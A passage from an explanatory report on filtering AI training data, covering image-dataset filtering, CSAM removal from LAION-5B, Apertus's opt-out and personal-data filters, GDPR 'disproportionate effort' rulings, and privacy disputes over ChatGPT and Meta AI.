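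For the final scan, OpenAI favoured recall over precision, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. The copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, but OpenAI gave no figure for the difference.

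### How the filter changed the balance of men and women

The test also showed that filtering had unintentionally worsened a gender imbalance. When prompted for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that images of women on the web are more often sexualised, and that the classifiers might also have been biased. Either would make the filter remove more images of women.

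The captions supported this explanation. Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5%. This change was modest across the whole dataset, yet women nearly disappeared from the pictures of chief executives, so a developer who checked only the overall balance could easily have missed the problem.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. If a filter removes half of the cat pictures and three quarters of the dog pictures, counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. To avoid listing every subject by hand, the team trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image is

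weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the model's errors on that image count four times as much. The team deliberately kept this classifier weak, because one that learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values.

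Weighting can restore proportions but not variety, because it only repeats images that passed the filters. For its next model, OpenAI changed the filters. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes looser broad filters for sex and violence, combined with narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This gave the model more training data and made it less biased against generating images of women.

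### Removing duplicates so that the model copies less

OpenAI also worked on the risk that a model may reproduce an image it trained on, which matters for private photographs. The team prompted an earlier model with 50,000 captions from its training data and found a few hundred copies. Nearly all were simple graphics that had many near-duplicates in the dataset.

Finding near-duplicates by checking every pair of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. The team instead sorted the images into 1,024 clusters and compared only images in the same cluster, which found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a test on part of the data. Using five different clusterings found 97%. If the clusters are about equal in size, all five rounds together need roughly 1/200 as many comparisons as checking every pair.

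Removing the duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter, but human judges slightly preferred the pictures from the resulting model. When the team repeated the test with the 50,000 captions, they found no copies. Deduplication leaves one copy of each image in the dataset, so it does not help a developer who is not allowed to possess the image.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of more than 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. The non-profit organisation LAION compiled the list from Common Crawl and ran its own filters for illegal content before releasing it. LAION does not host the images, so developers download them from the original websites. Parts of the list supplied training data for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

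In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION's filters had missed child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes hundreds of known images, as well as new candidates that outside organisations then verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* lists 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because the Stanford team checked only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

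LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

### Matching against lists of known files

Thiel relied mainly on hash matching against child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse content. They reported the matches to the US clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

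A cryptographic hash depends on the exact contents of a file, so identical files always match and false matches are extremely rare. But resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is based on what the picture looks like, so altered copies still have similar hashes.

Neither kind detects new material, because an image is listed only after someone has found it and passed it to an organisation that keeps a list. Classifiers can flag new images, but they make mistakes, and the law limits who may collect the illegal examples needed to train and test them.

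For the re-release, LAION (2024) used cryptographic hashes of the images in LAION-5B, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against people replacing the pictures behind its links. It could therefore check the whole list without downloading an image or opening a link.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
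| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All sources, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The two charities' lists together account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089, or nearly half, matched only the hashes from Stanford, which Thiel had collected by investigating this dataset. A developer who used only the charities' 16.2 million cryptographic hashes would have missed them. Some of these links may have led to altered copies of known images, and others to new material that Thiel found by other methods. Outside organisations had not validated all of Stanford's suspected images, so some may have been lawful.

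LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse material known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead by then. This is reasonable for exact copies of known files. LAION also uses the count to argue that claims of many thousands of such links are false. That goes too far, because matching against a list can't show how much unlisted material there is.

The known links made up about one in 2.6 million entries, so sampling of the kind China's standard requires would almost certainly have found none of them. LAION concluded that even the best current filters cannot guarantee protection on their own, and recommended that anyone collecting images from the web get hash lists from child-protection organisations.

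To reduce the risk from unlisted material, LAION also removed entries if an image classifier gave them a high score and their captions contained suspicious words. This removed 65 million entries, or about 29,000 for every known link. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million, including most other sexual content. That is still only 3% of the original list, a loss that matters little for a general image dataset.

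LAION removed some personal data as well. Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links to lawful images that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed every entry that matched one of the links.

### Old copies, trained models and new images

Withdrawing the list did not delete the copies that other people had already made. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data. LAION's solution was for holders of the old list to delete every entry missing from the new one, which works only if they choose to do it. Tens of millions of harmless links are also missing from the new list, so comparing the two doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

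ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements. But the clean-up did not change models already trained on the old images, and it did not solve the problem for public datasets in general. The child-safety organisation Thorn (2026) names a second open image dataset that contained abuse images.

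Removing the known files may do little to stop a model from producing new abuse images. Fortune (2023) reported that, before the Stanford study, researchers had thought image generators produced such material by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and innocent photographs of children. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, agrees that models can do this but says the abuse images in the training data probably also had some influence. It describes repeated copies as a particular concern because they reinforce the images of specific victims.

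Some people have therefore proposed removing all pictures of children from training data. Cretu and seven co-authors (2025) tested this with a harmless substitute for the abusive content. They found that current detectors cannot find every child in a dataset, and that missing even a small percentage leaves the model with much of the ability the filter was meant to remove. CISPA, the German research centre where Cretu works, summarises the study in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. The filter would also remove ordinary pictures of families and schools. Deleting illegal photographs is still worthwhile for the sake of the people in them, and developers must not possess them anyway, but preventing a model from generating new ones requires other safeguards.

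### Apertus and the pages whose owners opted out

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team published its data preparation scripts, so outsiders can examine the filtering in far more detail than for most released models.

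The Apertus team began by applying website owners' robots.txt rules from January 2025 to everything collected since 2013. A site's robots.txt file tells automated crawlers which pages to stay away from. Most developers who respect these rules at all apply the ones that were in force when the page was copied. But many owners added rules against AI crawlers only after 2023, when Common Crawl had already been copying their pages for years.

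They took the million English and the million non-English websites that contributed the most text, and downloaded every robots.txt file they could still reach. If a site blocked any of the AI crawlers on their list, they removed the blocked content from all years of the data. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. They treated a site with no available file as usable, so text from a defunct website stayed in even if its owner would have objected.

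Removing text by its source is simple because the program never has to interpret the text, but this method misses copies on other sites. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, studied this kind of filter on FineWeb-Edu. Filtering reduced the share of documents that had a run of 50 words in common with an article from the *New York Times* website by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. To remove a particular article, a developer would have to search for its text as well as its address.

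### What the opt-outs cost in performance

Fan and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with the opted-out pages and one with them filtered out. The filtered model averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, and the unfiltered model averaged 42.5%. This small advantage comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and the filtered model averaged 0.3 points less on the other nine tests. Each model was trained only once, so neither difference means much.

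The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, which made up another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6%. They think other pages repeat most of what the news sites contain. This redundancy protects a model's general knowledge, but it also makes one publisher's work hard to remove.

The losses were in specialised knowledge. Filtering made the model worse at facts that come from tables and lists, and at resisting claims written to mislead it. The model also did worse on medicine, because several large medical sites had opted out. When Fan and colleagues put those sites back for the last 100 billion of 1.7 trillion training tokens, the score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter run, the biomedical research score did not improve.

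Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison leaves out the effect of having less text. Apertus has no unfiltered version to compare it with. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. No evidence so far links those weaknesses to the filters, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the opt-outs explain little of them. Public AI, a non-profit service that hosts the model, announced version 1.5 in July 2026. On its *Apertus* page, the Swiss AI Initiative still promises to respect opt-outs and remove personal data.

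### Toxic text and copied text

For toxic text, the Apertus team trained a classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents in each language with the highest scores. A fixed share is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much of the text is toxic. If 1% of Dutch documents are toxic, at least four fifths of the documents removed are harmless, and if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents remain in the data.

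The filter also covered less of the corpus than its description suggests. The team did not apply it to FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu, because a classifier had already selected those collections for educational content. FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the 70-billion-parameter model's first 5 trillion training tokens. The team filtered for toxicity only in the 20 languages with the most text.

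As a second safeguard against copying, they trained the model with Goldfish loss, which ignores the model's errors on a small share of the tokens, about 2%, so that it never learns complete passages word for word. In tests with planted extracts from old books, this largely prevented verbatim recall even when the model had trained on a passage 128 times. The method reduces the harm from personal data that a filter misses, although a model could still learn a fact about someone and state it in other words.

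### Why e-mail addresses are easy to find

The team looked for three kinds of personal data: e-mail addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) and IBANs (international bank account numbers). They used regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. The pattern for an e-mail address, for example, is a string without spaces, followed by an @ sign and a domain name containing a dot. The program replaced each match with a marker and kept the rest of the page.

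Such patterns need very little computation and work in almost any language. An IBAN also contains two check digits, calculated from the rest of the number, which a program can use to reject about 99% of random strings in the right format. But some harmless text has the same form as personal data, such as the software version number 2.10.0.1, which could also be an IP address. The team found false alarms so common in code and mathematics that they left personal data in those parts of the corpus.

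Patterns also miss disguised e-mail addresses, such as "anna at example dot org". Hernández-Cano and colleagues call their method "best-effort" and do not report its recall or precision. Even high recall can leave a lot of personal data in a corpus of this size. If the corpus contained 100 million e-mail addresses, a pattern that caught 99.9% of them would miss 100,000.

### Why health and beliefs are hard to find

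The three patterns do not cover names, home addresses or special category data (information on matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation, which EU law protects most strictly). No pattern of characters distinguishes sentences that reveal someone's health. "She takes insulin every morning" reveals health information if the page identifies the woman, but not if she is a character in a novel or an example in a nursing textbook. "He spends his Fridays at the mosque" may reveal a man's religion, or he may work there as an electrician.

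Sometimes private details emerge only when documents are combined. One page may name a school's chemistry teacher, and another may mention that the school's only chemistry teacher is having chemotherapy. Anyone who reads both pages can identify the patient, but a filter that scores each document separately will miss the connection.

To find special category data, a program has to identify the subject of a text, determine whether it concerns a real person, and assess whether a reader could work out who that person is. A classifier for medical text would not be enough. Rathi and Radford's token filter could recognise medical words in context, but it was built to flag both textbooks and patients' letters. Removing every document that contains both a name and a medical term would be much simpler, but it would also remove biographies, obituaries and much of the history of medicine.

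A large language model could make many of these judgements. Minder and colleagues' estimates imply that annotating 15 trillion tokens would take between 1.6 million and 255 million GPU-hours, though yes-or-no answers would take less. For comparison, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b in 2.1 million GPU-hours. A developer could reduce the computation by running the large model only on documents that a small classifier identifies as mentioning both a person and a sensitive subject, but anything the classifier missed would stay in the corpus.

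The error rate of such a system would also be expensive to measure. If one document in a thousand reveals something sensitive about an identifiable person, annotators would have to read about half a million randomly chosen documents to find 500 examples. Even careful annotators would often disagree about whether a description is enough to identify somebody, whereas they can recognize an e-mail address at a glance.

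## How courts and regulators have tested pleas of disproportionate effort

European data protection law excuses organisations from some duties when meeting them would take "disproportionate effort". A developer that would need millions of GPU-hours to find health data in its corpus might argue that the law cannot reasonably expect it to look. Authorities in Poland and the United Kingdom have tested the plea of disproportionate effort against companies that held data on millions of people. Both cases concerned telling people that a company had their data, not filtering training data. They are still relevant to the claim that removal is too expensive, because they show what a company must prove before cost excuses it.

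### Where the GDPR allows the plea

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. Both put duties on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use people's data.

Article 14 covers data that a controller got from a source other than the person concerned, such as a public register or a website. The controller must tell the person who it is, what it uses the data for, where the data came from and what rights the person has, normally within a month. Article 14(5)(b) lifts this duty where informing people "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort", and mentions archiving, research and statistics in particular. The regulation's preamble lists the number of people and the age of the data among the relevant factors. A controller that relies on the exception must still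 protect people's interests, for example by publishing the information.

Article 19 requires a controller that has corrected or erased someone's data to tell each recipient of that data about the change, unless this is impossible or "involves disproportionate effort".

The right to erasure, in Article 17, has no such general exception. A controller must erase a person's data "without undue delay" if, for example, it no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. The exceptions protect other interests, including free expression, legal claims and research that erasure would seriously impair. Article 17 makes no allowance for what it costs a controller to delete its own data. Cost matters only under Article 17(2), which requires a controller that has made the data public to take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants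 links and copies erased.

A developer cannot refuse a valid erasure request by citing Article 14(5)(b). It may be able to refuse if it shows that it cannot identify the person in its data, but that depends on whether it can find the data at all, not on the expense. A further argument, that a developer cannot remove data from a trained model, has come up in proceedings about ChatGPT and Meta AI.

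### Bisnode: letters to six million traders

Bisnode, a data analytics company, sold reports on Polish businesses, including millions of sole traders whose details it had copied from public registers. The Personal Data Protection Office's published ruling, *Decision ZSPR.421.3.2018* (2019), does not name the company, but Global Data Review's *Bisnode receives first Polish GDPR fining decision over scraped data* (2019) does.

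In April 2018, just before the GDPR began to apply, Bisnode emailed a notice to every sole trader for whom it had an email address, 682,439 people by its own count. It also put the notice on its website but did not contact another 6,671,368 people. It had postal addresses for 6,490,226 of them and only mobile numbers for the rest.

Bisnode argued that registered letters would cost more than PLN 33.7 million, about 97% of its 2018 revenue of PLN 34.8 million, before adding printing, staff time and returned mail. The company said it might have to leave the Polish market. It also pointed to a 2016 case in which the previous regulator had accepted a website notice from a similar company.

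The Polish regulator rejected the plea. It reasoned that writing to people does not take disproportionate effort when a company already has their addresses, and that the GDPR does not require registered post. The company in the earlier case had used a register that listed no addresses. The register entries for shareholders and board members in Bisnode's own database also had no contact details, and the regulator accepted that searching for them elsewhere "could mean" disproportionate effort.

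The regulator treated Bisnode's plea of cost as evidence that the company had broken the law deliberately to save money, and counted this as an aggravating factor. It fined Bisnode PLN 943,470, about €220,000, and gave it three months to inform everyone it had left out. The fine was less than 3% of the postage Bisnode had estimated, so sending the notices could cost the company far more than the fine.

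A Warsaw court partly sided with Bisnode, annulling the amount of the fine and the part of the decision about people who had stopped trading. In *III OSK 2538/21* (2023), Poland's highest administrative court, the Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny, dismissed a further appeal. According to the Personal Data Protection Office, the judges held that the exception must be read narrowly and should as a rule apply to processing for public purposes, such as research, statistics and archives. The regulator had to reconsider the fine and how to treat former traders, but Bisnode still had to inform current ones.

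That duty was still expensive. By Bisnode's figures, about 2.9 million of the people for whom it had only a postal address had stopped trading. Registered letters to the other 3.6 million would have cost about PLN 18.5 million, more than half its annual revenue.

### Experian: a breach without an excuse

Experian, the credit reporting company, also runs a marketing business that profiles about 51 million people, nearly every adult in the UK. Each profile combines up to 13 known facts with up to 370 predictions, such as how likely the person is to own a pet. In October 2020 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ordered Experian to directly notify everyone whose data it had obtained from other sources, or stop using the data. Experian appealed.

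In *Experian Limited v The Information Commissioner* (First-tier Tribunal, 2023), the head of Experian's marketing business estimated that sending notices to everyone would cost £16.9 million for printing, postage and in-house support. A call centre to handle questions could bring the total to £37.7 million. He said the business, which had made a profit of about £9 million in its most recent financial year, would need four or five years to recover the cost.

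About nine in ten of the 51 million people had received a privacy notice from a lender or another website, with links leading to Experian's own explanation. The tribunal found that these people already had the information, which is an exception under Article 14 separate from disproportionate effort. It therefore did not have to decide whether notifying all 51 million would take disproportionate effort.

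The other 5.3 million had received no notice because their data came from public sources, mainly the open electoral register. Experian argued that notifying them would take disproportionate effort. The tribunal read the exception narrowly and rejected the argument, holding that a "considerable business expense" was not enough. It said Experian should have paid for notices over time as part of routine compliance, or chosen not to use the data if it found the cost too high.

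After finding a breach, the tribunal had to choose a remedy, and at this stage the cost helped Experian. The tribunal considered the impact of paying for all the notices at once and the practical difficulty of identifying the 5.3 million people. It expected most of them to throw the letter away and some to be confused or even distressed. It also thought it unlikely that anyone had suffered damage or distress from not being notified. It concluded that ordering Experian to notify the group now would be disproportionate.

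The order it issued is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. It gave Experian three months to set up a system for notifying people whose data came from three public sources, and another twelve months to notify everyone it had identified by then. The order made no exception for people already in the database, but it exempted anyone whose data Experian had also obtained from its credit business, its consumer services or commercial suppliers, and anyone whose data Experian stopped using for marketing. Experian could also have the public registers include the notice in their own messages. The order was therefore much narrower than the regulator's.

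The Commissioner appealed, and a judge suspended the order until the appeal ended. Three Upper Tribunal judges dismissed the appeal in *Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024), although they called the earlier decision "neither well-structured nor well-reasoned". Experian had not challenged the finding about the 5.3 million, so that finding stood.

| Question | First-tier Tribunal, 2023 | Upper Tribunal, 2024 |
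|---|---|---|
| Did most people already have the information? | Yes: Experian won | Upheld |
| Did disproportionate effort excuse the missing 5.3 million notices? | No: the regulator won | Not appealed |
| Was Experian's privacy website clear enough? | Yes: Experian won | Upheld |
| Did Experian have to stop using credit reference data for marketing? | No: Experian won | Not appealed |

The Upper Tribunal did not rule on the meaning of "disproportionate effort", so the narrow reading comes from the First-tier Tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other tribunals. However, Poland's highest administrative court also read the term narrowly.

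### California's definition

The GDPR does not define "disproportionate effort", but the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act do. Under those regulations, effort is disproportionate when the time or resources a business would spend responding to a person's request significantly outweigh the foreseeable impact on that person of not responding. The size of the business, the nature of the request and technical limitations are all relevant.

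In one of the regulations' examples, the plea may succeed if the data is hard to search, the business keeps it only for legal compliance and makes no commercial use of it, and the person would suffer no material effect. The plea is much weaker when someone asks a business to correct false information that it sells, and that person could lose a service or an opportunity because of the error.

A business that has failed to set up adequate processes for handling requests cannot plead disproportionate effort, because it would be using its own neglect as an excuse. The First-tier Tribunal reasoned similarly when it said Experian should have spread the cost of notices over the years.

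As in Europe, California limits the plea to certain duties. A business can use it, for example, when it would otherwise have to tell companies that bought a person's data to delete their copies, but it must explain to that person in detail why the effort would be disproportionate. California's law also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information, including lawfully available government records. That definition probably would not have covered much of the data in the Bisnode and Experian cases.

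### Who has to prove what

The company has to show that an exception applies. The Upper Tribunal took this view of the exception for people who already have the information, and the GDPR generally requires controllers to be able to show that they comply.

Regulators also need evidence, particularly about harm. The Commissioner's main witness said Experian's work would distress people, but accepted under cross-examination that this evidence was "completely wrong, completely misleading and perverse". The Commissioner also offered no evidence in reply to Experian's account of the economic impact. Experian still lost on disproportionate effort, but the Commissioner's weak evidence helped it when the tribunal chose a remedy.

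A detailed cost estimate is no use if it prices the wrong thing. Bisnode's figure was for sending 6,490,226 registered letters, which works out at PLN 5.20 each, but the law did not require registered post. Even at half that price, postage would have taken nearly half of a year's revenue, and nothing in the regulator's reasoning suggests that the lower estimate would have changed the result.

Experian's estimate covered all 51 million people, at between 33p and 74p each. At the same rates, notifying only the 5.3 million would have cost between £1.8 million and £3.9 million, or about 20–44% of a year's profit. The true cost might have been higher, since Experian would also have had to identify the people in that group. Even so, a plea of disproportionate effort can depend heavily on whether the company counts the cost of notifying everyone in its database or only the people in dispute.

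If a court applied this reasoning to a training corpus, a developer would need to base its cost estimate on the cheapest method that works, not on running a large model over every document.

### Whether scale is an excuse

Both companies faced large bills because they had chosen to hold data on millions of people, and neither the Polish regulator nor the First-tier Tribunal accepted the cost as an excuse. The regulator noted that Bisnode had been in business for more than 25 years and earned its money from the data. It reasoned that a professional data company should plan for the cost of obeying the law. An AI developer that chose to collect billions of web pages could expect the same response.

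The GDPR's preamble does allow the number of people to count, and a rule that ignored it would make some large research projects impossible. But the preamble mentions numbers in connection with archiving, research and statistics, and Poland's highest administrative court thought the exception was mainly meant for these kinds of work. A university building a public research corpus would therefore have a stronger case than a company building a commercial one.

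Whether a company has people's contact details may matter even more than how many people it must notify. Bisnode lost over traders whose addresses it held, but the regulator accepted that searching for missing addresses might be a disproportionate effort. Most people mentioned in a web corpus have left no address there, so a developer would have to collect more personal data to contact them. This gives AI developers a better argument against individual notices than Bisnode had. It doesn't help them against a duty to delete, because they can delete a passage without contacting anyone.

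### What people lose, and whether something cheaper would do

People who do not know that a company has their data cannot object to its use. By September 2018, 12,630 people had objected to Bisnode's processing. If all of them had learned of it from the company's emails, that would be 1.9% of those informed. At the same rate, notices to the other 6.67 million people would have produced more than 120,000 further objections.

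Experian received about 5,000 opt-out requests in a typical year, or one for every 10,000 people in its database. The two figures come from different countries and kinds of business, so the gap may have several causes, but it is what one would expect if a direct message prompts more people to act than a link in a lender's privacy notice.

The tribunal gave more weight to the consequences of the processing, and found that the worst likely result for someone in Experian's database was receiving a marketing leaflet. Neither case involved special category data such as health records, and the tribunal remarked that sharing intimate health details would require more transparency than sharing someone's preferred supermarket. A developer whose corpus contained medical records could not count on the same leniency.

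Cheaper substitutes for notifying people individually were enough only in some circumstances. Links were enough for most people in Experian's database because they had received them from companies they were already dealing with. Bisnode's website notice was not enough because a sole trader who had never heard of Bisnode had no reason to visit its site. A controller may have to publish a notice as a protection once the Article 14(5)(b) exception applies, but publishing one does not show that the exception applies.

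Filtering also removes harmless text, which may make the model less useful. A developer could ask a court to weigh that loss along with the computing bill. Neither case had to address this question, because sending a letter costs a company money but leaves its data intact. The decisions therefore give little indication of how much the loss would count.

The closest either case came to addressing a trained model was a short passage in the First-tier Tribunal's decision. Experian had used some of the data to build statistical models and might continue to profit from them. The tribunal held that any further processing of data collected without the required notice would remain unlawful, even if the models contained it only in anonymised form, and told Experian to consider how it could stop. But the tribunal made no order about the models, because it could not order steps that were "unclear or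 incapable of implementation". A company can therefore be in breach over the data used to build a model without being ordered to remove that data's influence, if nobody can tell the tribunal how to do it.

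## ChatGPT, Meta AI and the argument that data cannot be removed

In disputes under the GDPR, AI developers have raised a difficulty like the one that kept the tribunal from making an order about Experian's statistical models. OpenAI told a complainant that it could not correct ChatGPT's output about him, which is a claim about changing a finished model. Meta's dispute in Germany was about whether the company could have removed more personal information from users' posts before training. Regulators have mostly accepted that a finished model is hard to change, so they expect developers to do more before training, though a German court was more lenient.

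### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023. It soon imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on the service, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) recounts. In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the limitation, including that people could have false information about them corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI said it could not yet correct errors but set up a way to request erasure, and the Garante let the service resume. The Garante had accepted technical difficulty as a reason to offer erasure instead of correction, but it still required one of the two.

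In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists the alleged breaches: training without a legal basis, having a poor privacy policy, not checking users' ages, failing to report a data leak, and not running an information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media, but did not order it to filter its corpus or retrain a model.

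The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court upheld the first without deciding the rest. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the judgment was based almost entirely on one procedural point. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully, or whether it could have removed personal data.

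### Blocking a name and correcting a fact

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained about ChatGPT on behalf of its founder, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, after ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for him. Fortune (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date and OpenAI told him this was impossible. heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that, according to noyb, OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking all information about him.

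OpenAI was right that it could not simply edit Schrems's date of birth, since a language model has no separate entry for him that an engineer can correct. The claim that blocking must be all or nothing is less convincing, because a classifier that checks ChatGPT's answers could in principle stop only those that give his date of birth. OpenAI would need a similar check for every disputed fact, and some wrong answers would get through, but it would not have to block every answer about Schrems.

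Filtering the training data would not have solved this problem. A model that has never learned a date can still produce one, just as Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false answers about botulism. CPO Magazine suggests that ChatGPT may even have got the date wrong partly because OpenAI filters some personal information out of its training data. To prevent such errors, a developer also has to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

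In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint about a more serious falsehood. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. According to Fortune (2025), the story was invented but included his real home town. No filter could have removed a report of the murders, since none existed. Removing the true details about Holmen might have made the story harder to connect with him, but it would not have stopped the model from inventing crimes.

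Both complaints rely on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. They are good evidence that OpenAI struggled to control a finished model's output about people, but little evidence about whether it could have found and deleted those people's data before training.

### The ChatGPT taskforce and technical impossibility

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. In its preliminary report, published in May 2024, the taskforce rejected the broadest form of the developers' argument, writing that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" (quoted in The Decoder). The GDPR requires companies to build data protection into a product from the start, so a company cannot design a system that is unable to comply and then use that as an excuse.

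The taskforce applied this reasoning to finished models as well as to training data. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* says the taskforce observed that OpenAI steered people from correction towards erasure because correction was technically complex. The taskforce also considered OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce's report did not explain how OpenAI should correct a model's parameters.

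The taskforce was more specific about what to do before training. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* describes safeguards that include not collecting certain kinds of data or using certain sources, and deleting or anonymising personal data already scraped. For special category data, the taskforce accepted that a developer could hardly examine every item in a huge collection, as the law firm Philip Lee notes. But it still expected the developer to filter out such data, first when choosing what to collect and then by deleting what got through.

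OpenAI would have to prove that its filters worked, according to DailyAI. That could be expensive, because annotators would have to read a very large random sample to measure recall. The taskforce did not set a minimum recall, so it left open how many misses the law would tolerate. Its position suggests that a developer with an imperfect but tested filter would fare much better than one that had not tried.

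### Meta's plan to train on public posts

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, starting on 27 May. It had postponed the plan by about a year while it talked to the Irish data protection authority and added safeguards, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May.

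Instead of asking users for consent, Meta relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis with three conditions: the company must have a lawful aim, it must need the data to achieve that aim, and people's interests must not outweigh its own. The court found that Meta met all three. For the second, it had to consider whether milder means would be enough. A report on boerse.de's *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie* quotes the court as saying that training undoubtedly needs large amounts of data and that nobody can reliably anonymise all of it.

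The point about anonymisation is sound, because a filter can delete a telephone number but can't reliably recognise every combination of details that would let a neighbour identify someone. However, a developer has many options between anonymising everything and training on all the posts, such as excluding groups devoted to illness or using fewer posts.

Whether such options count depends on how well they must work. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which guides national regulators on AI models, the EDPB asks whether a less intrusive alternative would achieve the aim "just as effectively". A developer can meet that test by showing that each alternative would make its model somewhat worse. But a footnote quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who thought, in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals, that an alternative need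 only "perform adequately". Meta would find that test much harder to meet. Fan and colleagues' models, for example, kept their general scores when the researchers removed pages from websites that had opted out.

### The measures that persuaded the Cologne court

Meta gave users a right to object and developed ways to remove identifying details from posts. The presiding judge said Meta had credibly shown that it intended to filter out details that easily identify a person, such as names, telephone numbers and account numbers.

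This approach avoids the hardest part of finding special category data, which is judging whether a sentence reveals something sensitive about a real person. The program only has to recognise and remove names, and the remaining text is harmless unless something else in the post identifies the person. Language software finds most names, though less reliably than it finds account numbers. The EDPB's opinion lists a similar measure, replacing names and e-mail addresses with invented ones, and describes it as particularly suitable for language models.

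Removing names has drawbacks. A model should be able to answer questions about Marie Curie, so a developer has to keep public figures' names and decide who counts as a public figure. Removing names also fails to protect privacy when the rest of a post identifies the person.

The right to object has a similar gap. It works best for people who know about Meta's plan and have an account. Someone whose depression is mentioned in a cousin's public post may never learn that there is anything to object to.

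### How the court dealt with sensitive data

The GDPR bans the use of special category data, with a short list of exceptions. One covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". In its published reasons, the Cologne court applied this exception to what users reveal about themselves in public posts.

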